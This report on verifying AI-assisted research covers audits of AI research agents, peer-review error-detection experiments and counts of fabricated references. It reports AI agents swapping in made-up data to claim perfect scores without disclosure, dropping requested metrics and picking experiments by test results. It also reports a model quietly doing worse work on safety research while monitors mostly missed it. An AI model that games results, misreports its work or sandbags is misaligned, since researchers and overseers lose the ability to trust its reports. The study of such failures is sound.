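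Readers cannot see data leakage in a paper because a correct description of the method reads the same whether or not the code followed it. Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 on data with 20% or 30% of the test labels flipped at random, so a properly tested model could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system leaked test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs after replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. The resulting papers did not disclose the substitutions.

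Misuse of metrics means reporting whichever measure of success looks best. The systems were given two equally valid measures, and the experimenters arranged the noise so that one would look worse. Neither system favoured the better-looking measure. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both with its own. A reader would see a sensible measure and a real number, and would need the original instructions to know that a requested measure was missing.

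In post-hoc selection, a system runs several experiments and uses the test results to choose which one to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A paper produced this way reports a real score, but the unreported experiments needed to interpret it are only in the logs.

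Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each flaw in 200 projects. Half of the projects had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
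| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

This auditor was practically useless when given only the paper. With the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the flawed projects but also 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 270, so only 22% of the flagged projects would have a flaw. The experimenters had to create the examples of leakage and metric misuse by editing projects and their logs, and edited flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones.

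A stronger auditor did far better, but it still needed the agent's records. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from one of their agent's reports and altered 25 to make the results look better. They scored the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The auditor scored 0.97 with the records and 0.27 with the report alone, so without the records it must have missed most of the altered claims. Calling all 50 claims false would have scored 0.67.

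The records also have to be in good order. Queen and colleagues repeated the test on a Kosmos report after changing its data-coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the obvious summary file pointed to another file instead of giving the true value. These audits also check only whether a report matches its records. If the analysis drops a year of data and the report accurately gives the resulting average, the audit will find no mismatch.

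### How people check AI-written work

Researchers often check AI-written code by seeing whether it runs. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly from people at US universities. Each person described one task they had given an AI tool and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. Running the code was the most common answer, at 53%. About 23% inspected the output, 19% read the code, and 8% compared the result with a known one. Automated tests were mentioned by 3%, and another person by 2%. These figures include only the checks people wrote down for a single task, so the real amount of checking was probably higher.

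These habits suit code that crashes, but not code that runs and gives a wrong answer. The most common task in the survey was handling data, which includes merging tables, and a merge that drops a year of data runs without an error message. Looking at the output may help if the person knows what to expect. But scientists often write code to find out something they don't know, so they may not recognize a wrong answer.

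Even a result that looks wrong may not prompt people to check their code. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, ran an experiment inside a coding test for research jobs at the World Bank. Candidates had to estimate the effect of a teaching programme on test scores. According to the documentation, a score of 99 meant the score was missing, and anyone who left the 99s in got a wrong answer. The real effect was about zero, but the mistake made the estimate positive for some candidates, as earlier studies had led them to expect, and negative for others.

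Among candidates who had shown that they could run a regression, 7.8% spotted the problem when the wrong result was expected and 8.8% when it was surprising. Candidates then analysed data from a second state, where the same mistake gave an effect in the opposite direction. About nine in ten had still not spotted it. Combining both questions, Ferman and Finamor estimate that a surprising result raises the chance of detection by 1.4 percentage points, or almost a fifth. This effect is borderline statistically significant.

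The experiment was not about AI, and job candidates under test conditions may check less than authors with their names on a paper. But the candidates had a strong reason to get the answer right, and the documentation told them about the 99s. If authors behave at all similarly, giving them the raw data and the code will not be enough. The small effect of surprise is also a concern, because mistakes that confirm an author's expectations are slightly more likely to survive.

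People who are warned that AI makes mistakes can still miss them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals reviewed AI-written analyses of marketing data. They had plain-language explanations of the code, repeated reminders that the AI often made mistakes, and an explicit request to find them. They still frequently missed critical flaws, many of which took no technical knowledge to recognise. Researchers know more about data analysis than these participants did, but they often use models for the parts of a project they know least about.

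Fluent output makes over-reliance more likely because it doesn't show where the errors are. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, people's confidence in their own checking was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves, but had no reliable connection with the checks they described. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced programmers did the opposite. O'Brien and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely on an AI more, whether or not it was right. Making people work on the problem before they saw the AI's answer reduced over-reliance but took more effort. An author could similarly write down the expected number of rows before asking a model to merge two tables.

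Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. They estimate that fully reviewing what their own swarms of agents produced in a few weeks would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but could not rule one out in the rest.

### Using a model as the second checker

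Researchers who lack time may ask another model to do the checking, or the same model in a new conversation. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried this during a scoping review, a survey of what has been written on a broad topic. After a person had copied information from the sources into a spreadsheet, the researchers planted errors in the entries for ten sources and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the spreadsheet with the original documents.

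The tool found two of 39 errors (5%) and confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates as correct. The researchers had swapped whole columns and rows, which put findings under the wrong heading or the wrong source. The tool detected none of these swaps and gave page numbers for misplaced entries. Its feedback would have made an author more confident in a spreadsheet full of mistakes.

Before the researchers planted any errors, the model had also suggested 53 changes to the spreadsheet, of which they thought only 12 might be useful. The set-up was probably part of the problem, since the model had to compare five documents with many entries in response to a single prompt. The model also dates from 2024, and Queen and colleagues got much better results from GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that 5% is far too low for current models. A team can test its own model by planting a few errors before relying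 on it.

People close to the work sometimes notice problems that automated checks miss. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its staff had seen a model do worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, while its monitors mostly missed the problem.

### What colleagues add

There is little evidence on colleague review of AI-assisted research. Cases like Sutter's, where a collaborator saw the problem within minutes, show that such review can work, but not how often it does. Only 2% of the accounts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey mentioned asking another person, but about a third of the same researchers said they regularly used code review. Some may have thought a single AI-written script too minor to show anyone.

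An experiment by Queen and colleagues resembles what happens when an author sends a colleague a draft and a link to the code. They planted errors in a paper about their agent's protein research and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had the paper and the code. Together they reported 21 problems, only one of which matched a planted error. Another four also had the agent's records and an AI assistant that could search them, and 14 of the 33 problems they reported matched planted errors.

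Eight people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the team was testing its own product. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the records from that of the assistant, because the second group got both. Reports that matched no planted error might be false alarms or real errors. Still, the first group's result is a reason not to assume that a colleague with access to the code will find what is wrong with it. The reviewers also checked the assistant's work. When it reported a numerical error, one of them pointed to a figure that contradicted the claim, and the assistant withdrew it.

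*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems translated into a form that a computer can check. People wrote the translations, and specialists on the team reviewed all of them. The team then ran several audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which led them to mistakes in 11 translations. They confirmed and corrected these mistakes before release. Human review had therefore missed at least one mistake in 22% of the translations. The share of mistakes it caught is unknown, because there is no count of those the reviewers had already removed.

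Other evidence has to come from software, where colleagues routinely read each other's code before accepting it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on patches (proposed changes to a program) that looked right but were wrong. At one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, even though 16 of those reviews described the defect. The model may have treated the behaviour in question as not required by the task. Anyone who read only the verdict would have missed the defect described in the comments. When the AI reviewers rejected a patch, they nearly always gave an input that made it fail or a command they had run, so a person could quickly test the complaint.

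Research code is harder to review than other software. A software reviewer has a description of what a patch is supposed to do, but a colleague reviewing a new analysis may have no correct answer to compare it with and has to work out whether each step does what the author intended.

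## How many errors human peer reviewers find

A journal's reviewers usually know less than a colleague would about how the authors did the work. Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many they found. In the largest of these experiments, the average reviewer found about 30% of the serious errors. All of these experiments predate ChatGPT.

### Experiments at the *BMJ*

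For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials. They also removed the authors' names and changed the titles. The trials covered topics like medical records, which reviewers from any specialty could follow. Reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had three weeks to review each paper and knew that the papers were part of a study.

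The experiment enrolled 607 reviewers, and *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). The slight rise is weak evidence that reviewers improved with practice, because those who reviewed only the first paper had found fewer of its major errors (2.11 on average) than those who continued (2.67).

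Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to groups. They may have noticed it more because checking for it is a standard part of appraising a trial. Even so, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection mentioned it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context.

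Some reviewers were much better than others. The number of errors they found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, it would be only about 1.4 (√(9 × 0.29 × 0.71)). Editors can partly tell who the good reviewers are. When 124 reviewers read a fictitious manuscript with planted flaws, the number of flaws they reported correlated at 0.53 with the ratings editors had given their reviews.

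An earlier *BMJ* experiment gave similar results. The journal planted eight errors in a paper it was about to publish and sent it to 420 people, of whom 221 returned a review. They found about two errors each. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. One group did not know they were in an experiment, and performance did not differ significantly between the groups, so it is less likely that the numbers were low because reviewers made little effort on an obvious test.

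In an emergency-medicine experiment published in 1998, reviewers read an invented manuscript whose results did not support its conclusions. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites the finding that 68% of them did not realise this. They could have found the error without special data or software, by comparing the manuscript's results with its conclusions.

### What two or three reviewers would find together

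Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer independently has a 29% chance of finding any given error, two reviewers together would find 49% of the errors and three would find 64%.

Those figures are too optimistic if some errors are harder to find than others, as the *BMJ* results suggest. Suppose that three of the nine errors are easy, with a 60% chance that a reviewer notices each one, and six are hard, with a 13% chance. A single reviewer would still find 2.58 errors on average, but additional reviewers would add less:

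| | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine equally difficult errors | 29% | 49% | 64% |
| Three easy errors and six hard ones | 29% | 44% | 54% |

In the second case, three reviewers would miss about four of the nine major errors, nearly all of them hard ones. The split between easy and hard errors is invented, but with any split that has the same average, a panel would catch fewer errors than the simple calculation predicts.

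### Positive results and famous authors

Reviewers are less critical of a paper that reports a positive result. In 2008 and 2009, two orthopaedics journals sent reviewers a fabricated report of a clinical trial. One version reported a difference between the treatments and the other reported none, but they were otherwise identical and contained the same planted errors. The 210 people who returned reviews found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other. They also gave the identical methods section a higher score in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53).

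The difference is much larger than the one in Ferman and Finamor's coding test, where a surprising result made candidates only slightly more likely to find their own mistake. Reviewers may be freer to doubt a result than the person who produced it. But the tasks were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

Famous authors can change a reviewer's verdict without changing how many errors the reviewer finds. *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (Flemming, 2016) describes an experiment in which 119 reviewers read the same invented manuscript, which contained five subtle mistakes. Half of them saw the names of two prominent surgeons, both past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (The Scientist, *Study*). With the names visible, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% when the journal hid them. The two groups found similar numbers of mistakes.

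In the earlier *BMJ* experiment, hiding the names instead made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection, but again made no significant difference to the number of errors they found. Hiding authors' names may therefore make a journal's decisions fairer, but it is unlikely to help reviewers catch more mistakes.

### Whether reviewers stop at the first fatal flaw

A common objection to these experiments is that a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has no reason to list the others. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, raised it in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had been a reviewer in the earlier *BMJ* experiment and did not know that the paper was a test. She told the editors that it had several fatal flaws, described three, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. She thinks many reviewers would have done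 the same, and she objects to treating peer review as a technical search for errors instead of a matter of scholarly judgement. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper.

In the later *BMJ* experiment, reviewers who did not recommend rejection listed fewer errors than those who did. If stopping early explained most of the missed errors, they should have listed more, since they had no reason to stop. The result does not refute Greenhalgh, because finding errors leads people to reject a paper, and those who rejected it may have seen more than they wrote down. But her explanation cannot account for the low numbers among reviewers who thought the paper could be published.

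The orthopaedics experiment with positive and negative results is a better test, because the manuscript looked sound. Of the reviewers who saw the positive version, 97% recommended publication, so almost none of them can have stopped looking for errors because they had already decided to reject it. Yet they found, on average, fewer than 0.5 planted errors each.

Accepting the objection in full means judging reviewers only by their verdicts. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right recommendation for all three of their papers. For the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who went on to review a later one recommended rejection, compared with 58% of those who reviewed only the first. At least three in ten therefore failed even by this standard. A panel would do better. If each of three reviewers independently has a 70% chance of recommending rejection, a majority will do so 78% of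 the time, and at least one will do so 97% of the time.

Reviewers are thus fairly good at rejecting a paper with nine major errors. Most flawed papers have fewer, and a reviewer who misses the only serious error may see no other reason to reject the paper. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding that error, three reviewers would all miss it 36% of the time. If it were one of the hard errors in the table, they would all miss it 66% of the time. For a paper like the one with the dropped year, the number of errors reviewers find matters more than their ability to recognise a very flawed manuscript.

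### Training, reminders and narrower tasks

Schroter and colleagues' experiment mainly tested whether training helps reviewers. One group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package, and a third had no training. Two to three months later, the trained groups found 2.96 and 3.14 major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, about six months after that, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for earlier performance.

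Training's effect on recommendations lasted longer. In the self-taught group, 91% recommended rejecting the third paper, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Training may have made reviewers harsher without making them much better at finding errors. All the papers in the experiment deserved rejection, so it couldn't show whether harsher reviewers would also reject sound papers by mistake.

Other kinds of training have done no better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, including some that tested mentoring or feedback from editors. On average, these measures did not improve the quality of reviews, although results varied widely between trials.

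Giving someone a narrower task had a much larger effect. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 119 people who had never reviewed a clinical trial. After a short online course, each of them used a tool called COBPeer to check one manuscript that a journal had already reviewed. They checked whether it gave specific information, such as how the researchers had randomised patients and what harms had occurred. They also compared the trial's primary outcome, the main thing it was designed to measure, with the one in the public register. A mismatch can mean that the researchers switched to an outcome that gave a better result.

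Two experienced systematic reviewers decided what was really missing from each manuscript. Chauvin and colleagues then compared the newcomers' answers with everything that the journal's own reviewers, 2.5 per paper on average, had written in the first round:

| | Newcomers using COBPeer | Journal's usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete items found | 86% | 20% |
| Complete items wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
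| Switched outcomes found | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched outcomes wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |

These omissions occurred naturally, so the results do not depend on how well an experimenter disguised a planted error. Over all nine checks, the usual reviewers asked for more information on 80 of the 421 items with a real problem (19%) and 131 of the 650 items without one (20%), so they were no more likely to flag a real gap than a complete item. Some of their requests may still have been reasonable, because the study counted an item as incomplete only if the gap would obstruct a later systematic review.

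The newcomers had much higher recall, but about four in ten of the problems they reported were false alarms. They were worst at judging whether a manuscript had reported harms properly. They found nearly every real gap in harms reporting but also flagged 44 of the 48 manuscripts that had no gap, so their judgment was of almost no use to an editor.

The conditions favoured the newcomers, who had one job, a list of prompts, and the knowledge that they were in a study, while the journals' reviewers had a whole paper to assess. But these differences are also the argument for creating a separate role, since the newcomers outperformed larger panels of more experienced people on a task that journals would like reviewers to do anyway.

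Asking the usual reviewers to do the task as well achieves much less. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, analysed two trials in which journals emailed reviewers a reminder of the ten most important items to check. Reviewers who got the reminder asked for clarification of 21.1% of the items, compared with 13.1% for those who did not.

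That gain fell from 8 percentage points to 4.2 among the manuscripts that were eventually published, and to 2.6 when Ramirez and colleagues counted only changes that authors made. Authors fixed about 55% of the items that reviewers queried. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of the Most Important Reporting Guideline Items*, by Speich, Mann and colleagues, found that 67.4% of the items in published reports of trial results were adequate with the reminder and 65.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A high detection rate is therefore of limited use if editors do not check whether authors have dealt with the problems.

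Another journal tried adding a separate review based on reporting guidelines. Of the papers that received it, 43% improved, compared with 20% of the others. However, the difference in quality scores between the groups as originally assigned was not quite statistically significant.

### Whether the figures apply to AI-assisted papers

No published trial as large as the *BMJ*'s appears to have measured how many errors human reviewers find in AI-assisted papers. The closest is the small experiment by Queen and colleagues, in which four reviewers with a paper and its code found only one planted error in an hour. There is little evidence even for ordinary papers. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (January 2026), Boudreau reviewed the published randomised experiments on live peer-review systems and concluded that causal research on the subject had been limited.

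The older results probably apply best to mistakes that a reader can see, such as a conclusion that goes beyond a paper's findings. Most reviewers in the emergency-medicine experiment missed that mistake, and AI systems such as the research agent Kosmos make it too. Reviewers also do not reliably notice fabricated references.

Reviewers probably find less than 30% of errors in code or data. The *BMJ* put all of its planted errors in the manuscript, where a perfect reviewer could have found every one. The dropped year would barely show in a manuscript. Reviewers also have little time to check code or data. Untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. In that time, a reviewer would have to read more than six lines a second to get through the 42,000 lines of code that an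 average Kosmos run executes.

AI-assisted papers may also be more likely to have the features that make reviewers less critical. An agent that runs several experiments and reports the best one will tend to produce positive results, and reviewers found half as many errors in a positive paper. Polished writing could influence verdicts as famous names did. But a reviewer who knows that a model did the analysis might check it more carefully. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility by giving reviewers the same errors in differently written or differently labelled papers.

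Growing workloads, like those at AAAI-26, may force organisers to recruit less experienced reviewers, but the effect on error detection is hard to predict. Reviewers who left the *BMJ* experiment early had found fewer errors, which suggests that the choice of reviewer matters. Yet the COBPeer newcomers did well with a clear list of things to check. The *BMJ* reviewers spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones and found slightly more errors, so time may matter less than it seems. But that paper may have been easier, and the weaker reviewers had left by then.

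Reviewers' own use of AI makes the older figures harder to apply. If the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram judged fully AI-written were spread at random and each paper had three reviews, about half of the papers (1 − 0.79³) would have at least one AI-written review. About 11% would have two or more, and those reviews would probably miss the same errors if they came from similar models. A model may well find mistakes its user would have missed, but when reviewers hide their use of AI, an editor cannot tell how much independent checking a paper has had.

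This also complicates repeating the *BMJ* experiment today, because the researchers would have to establish which reviewers had used a model. They could plant errors that AI-assisted work tends to contain, such as a real number attributed to the wrong experiment, and give only some of the reviewers the code and logs. They would also need to include sound papers, since a reviewer who is suspicious of everything would do well if every paper were badly flawed.

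## Fabricated references followed from draft to journal

Researchers can use fabricated references to test these checks on real papers, without planting errors. Anyone can find out whether a cited work exists, at any stage, without seeing the authors' data or knowing the subject. The title of an invented work usually stays the same from one version of a paper to the next, so researchers can count the invented works in a preprint and see how many are gone from the journal article.

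### From the model to the manuscript

The models researchers used in 2024 and 2025 often invented references. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. It made up nearly 20% of the 176 references. Of the rest, 45% contained errors, often in the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier.

Authors who check their citations can still miss a fabricated one. Topaz told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had gone through every citation before submitting the article, but he missed a false reference.

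Atallah, a psychologist who trains postdoctoral fellows in San Francisco, knew her drafts contained false references. She told Retraction Watch that each round of revision added sources that did not exist, although she kept her real ones in a reference manager. She deleted some of the suspect references and left others to check later, in case they were real but hard to find. Then, she says, she accidentally sent the journal the wrong draft.

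Nobody knows how many fabricated references authors delete before anyone else sees a draft, so the counts begin with papers the authors considered finished.

### Counting 111 million references

The largest count is by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. They then tried to find each cited title:

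1. They searched two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and accepted small differences, such as three changed characters or a missing subtitle. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They had GPT-4o-mini pick out news stories, policy documents and other non-academic sources, which they excluded. That left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They used the model to correct titles that their software had misread, and searched again. The unmatched share fell to 1.54%.
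4. They looked for the rest in Google Scholar. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, they accepted a reference if the work had its own record or if its title turned up in at least three others.

A reference that fails all four steps may still be real. People misspell titles and cite obscure journals, and they did so before ChatGPT. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier rate as ordinary error and count only the increase as fabrication:

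fabricated share in a given month = unmatched share in that month − unmatched share in November 2022

They adjusted for the journals and conferences that people cite, so a shift towards poorly indexed ones should not look like fabrication.

Suppose that 8 references in 1,000 had no match in 2022 and 11 in 1,000 have none now. The estimate for the whole archive is then 3 fabricated references per 1,000, but nobody can tell which of the 11 they are, so the method can't show that a particular paper contains one.

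By August 2025, the estimated share of references that were fabricated had reached 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, or about 12,700 references that month. The 2025 total of 146,932 is partly a forecast, because the data stop in August and Zhao and colleagues extended the growth curve to December.

They consider this figure conservative, but it could be wrong in either direction. If a model rewords the title of a real paper, as seems to have happened to Cabanac's preprint, the reference counts as fabricated even though the paper exists. The Google Scholar step can also accept works that don't exist. Tay writes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that such references circulated before language models, and describes one with 43 citations in Google Scholar. The three-record rule would count it as genuine. Zhao and colleagues found a growing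 number of these entries, so looking up a title is becoming a slightly less reliable test.

Both the timing and the pattern across fields suggest that language models are responsible. On arXiv, subfields with more signs of AI-written text had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44). Most of the growth was in papers with only a few fabricated references, so the typical case is one or two in a mostly genuine list. The share of arXiv papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points.

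Papers by one author or a small team had substantially higher rates of fabricated references than papers by large teams. Co-authors may be catching them, a check that hardly anyone has measured. But the difference could also come from who works in small teams. Last-named authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. Less experienced researchers may rely more on a model for citations and know less of the literature they cite. Separating the two explanations would require comparing drafts from before and after co-authors read them.

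### What moderators and journals let through

Moderators at arXiv use screening software but don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that the moderators had rejected and found that fabricated references were about 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted papers. But moderators accept most submissions, so an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references passed moderation.

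If the two figures cover the same period, the rejected papers contained about 6% of all references but 21% of the fabricated ones. Moderators therefore screen out more fabricated references than they would by rejecting papers at random, probably because fabricated references tend to appear in papers with other faults that moderators do look for.

To measure how many fabricated references remain after publication, Zhao and colleagues began with 9,245 bioRxiv preprints that had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, journals or conferences had published 3,992 of them, and the researchers could get the published reference lists for 2,241 of those from PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there after reviewers, editors, copy-editors and authors had all had a chance to remove them.

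This figure leaves out manuscripts that editors rejected because of their references, unless another journal later published them. Editors may often catch errors this way. Johnston told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of their references. Joe Shockman, who runs the reference-checking company Grounded AI, told them that its software flags roughly ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work.

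Shockman has a product to sell, and part of that drop would occur anyway because journals reject many weak papers on other grounds. Still, his observation is compatible with the 85.3%, because journals may both reject many papers with fabricated references and rarely remove those references from the papers they accept.

Multiplying the two pass rates (0.788 × 0.853 = 0.67) illustrates how much two checks in a row can miss, but it doesn't show that two-thirds of the fabricated references in submitted preprints ended up in journals. The 78.8% covers everything submitted to arXiv, while the 85.3% covers biology papers that had already passed bioRxiv's screening and found a publisher. Most of the affected bioRxiv preprints had not found one. If the fabricated references were spread evenly among the affected preprints, only about 37% (0.43 × 0.853) had reached a journal by December 2025. The rest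 were still in preprints, where people can read and cite them.

Among the biomedical journals, the rate of fabricated references was markedly lower in the tenth with the highest impact and markedly higher in the tenth with the lowest. Across the rest, it varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear trend.

### Why two audits of the same archive disagree

Topaz's team also used PubMed Central, but tried to identify individual fabricated references. According to Retraction Watch, the share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the affected papers by February 2026, though they'd had little time to deal with the newest.

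One paper in 277 is 0.36% of papers, while the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive is a share of references, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. 林 reports that Topaz's team found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. With about 39 checkable references per paper, that is roughly one reference in 7,000, compared with one in 370 in Zhao and colleagues' estimate for a few months earlier.

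The totals are just as far apart. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The librarian Tay gives Topaz's total, for papers from 2023 to early 2026, as 4,046. (Retraction Watch printed 4,406, probably by swapping two digits. The lower number makes the overall rate one in 24,000 instead of one in 22,000.)

Much of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz's team could not check. The papers they studied contained 125 million references, and they checked the 97 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that links to a record in the database. An invented work has no record, so a reference to it can have an identifier only if a model or a publisher's software attached the wrong one. Many of the most obvious fabrications were therefore probably among the 28 million references left out.

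The team also had to keep false alarms very rare, because a rate of just 0.01% across 97 million references would produce 9,700 of them, more than twice the number of fabrications the team reported. They used a language model to separate fabricated references from harmless differences such as shortened titles, and people then checked a sample. Topaz puts the accuracy at 91%. Flemyng told Retraction Watch that the sample was 500 records and that the published letter gave too little detail about the method. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem of false alarms by subtracting the old error rate, but they cannot give an editor a list of fabricated references to act on.

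A third count falls between the two. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, from five large publishers and all fields. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 they found at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22 the flagged references were real, and 13 cases were unclear. Even if no other publication had a fabricated reference, those 65 are 1.6% of the sample, about seven times Topaz's rate for the same year.

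Topaz's figures are therefore better treated as a minimum than as an estimate of the total. Zhao and colleagues' count is probably closer to the true total, with some reworded titles of real papers included by mistake. Both teams found the same trend, with the sharpest rise in mid-2024.

### Why reviewers miss them

Rates are higher in computer science. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked accepted papers from four conferences with RefChecker, a program that searches several databases and then the web. In 2025, roughly one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, had at least two references that were probably fabricated. Some award-winning papers had at least one. RefChecker ignores a wrong year or venue but counts a reference to a real paper as fabricated if the author list is badly wrong, so its definition is wider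 than Zhao and colleagues'.

GPTZero had reported fabricated references in about 1% of NeurIPS papers, and it had a commercial reason to find many. Russinovich and colleagues, whose program is free, found more. Their scan cost about four cents a paper at one venue, so checking all 5,290 accepted NeurIPS papers at that price would have cost little more than $200. Neither count can be used to work out how often reviewers caught fabricated references, because both cover only accepted papers.

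Ansari sorted GPTZero's 100 examples by what was wrong with them. In 66, the whole reference was invented. Another 27 mixed real and false details, and four attached a working identifier to the wrong title and authors. One of the mixed references names nine power-systems engineers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but gives a false title, volume and page range. A reviewer in that field might recognise the names and not check the other details.

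A fabricated reference that Naddaf and Quill give as an example would pass several quick checks. Its listed first author studies the topic, the co-authors have written with her before, the volume number fits the year, and the DOI begins like others from that journal. Familiar names may be typical of fabricated references. When Zhao and colleagues could link the names in a fabricated reference to real people, those people had published 69% more papers than the authors in comparable genuine references.

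Ansari gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category of fault, so all 100 were bound to combine at least two kinds. Ansari stresses this combination, which would explain why a partial check so often reassures. Some of the 100 were implausible, however. One named its authors as John Smith and Jane Doe, and another as "Firstname Lastname". Anyone who read those lines would have spotted the fakes. The three to five reviewers on each paper had probably not read the reference list closely, and when nobody looks at the references, a convincing fake is no more likely to get through than a crude one.

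### Whether fabricated references are disappearing

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past", probably referring to a paper published on 2 November. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) tested 20 newer models by repeating the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. One finding, from 2023, was that 55% of the citations ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the best models' rate of fake citations is at or near zero.

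That is good evidence about models, but Queen and Zou did not examine published papers. A paper that comes out in December 2026 may have been written a year earlier, and its authors may have used a free or outdated model. Topaz acquired his false reference while using AI to polish a finished manuscript, which is a different task from asking for a short review. A model that no longer invents sources when writing a review may still corrupt one when polishing a manuscript.

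Until early 2026, wider use of models outweighed their falling error rates. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that about nine in ten biomedical papers already show signs of AI-assisted writing. If that is right, the trend can't continue much longer, at least in biomedicine. But fewer researchers let a model find their references, so that practice may still spread.

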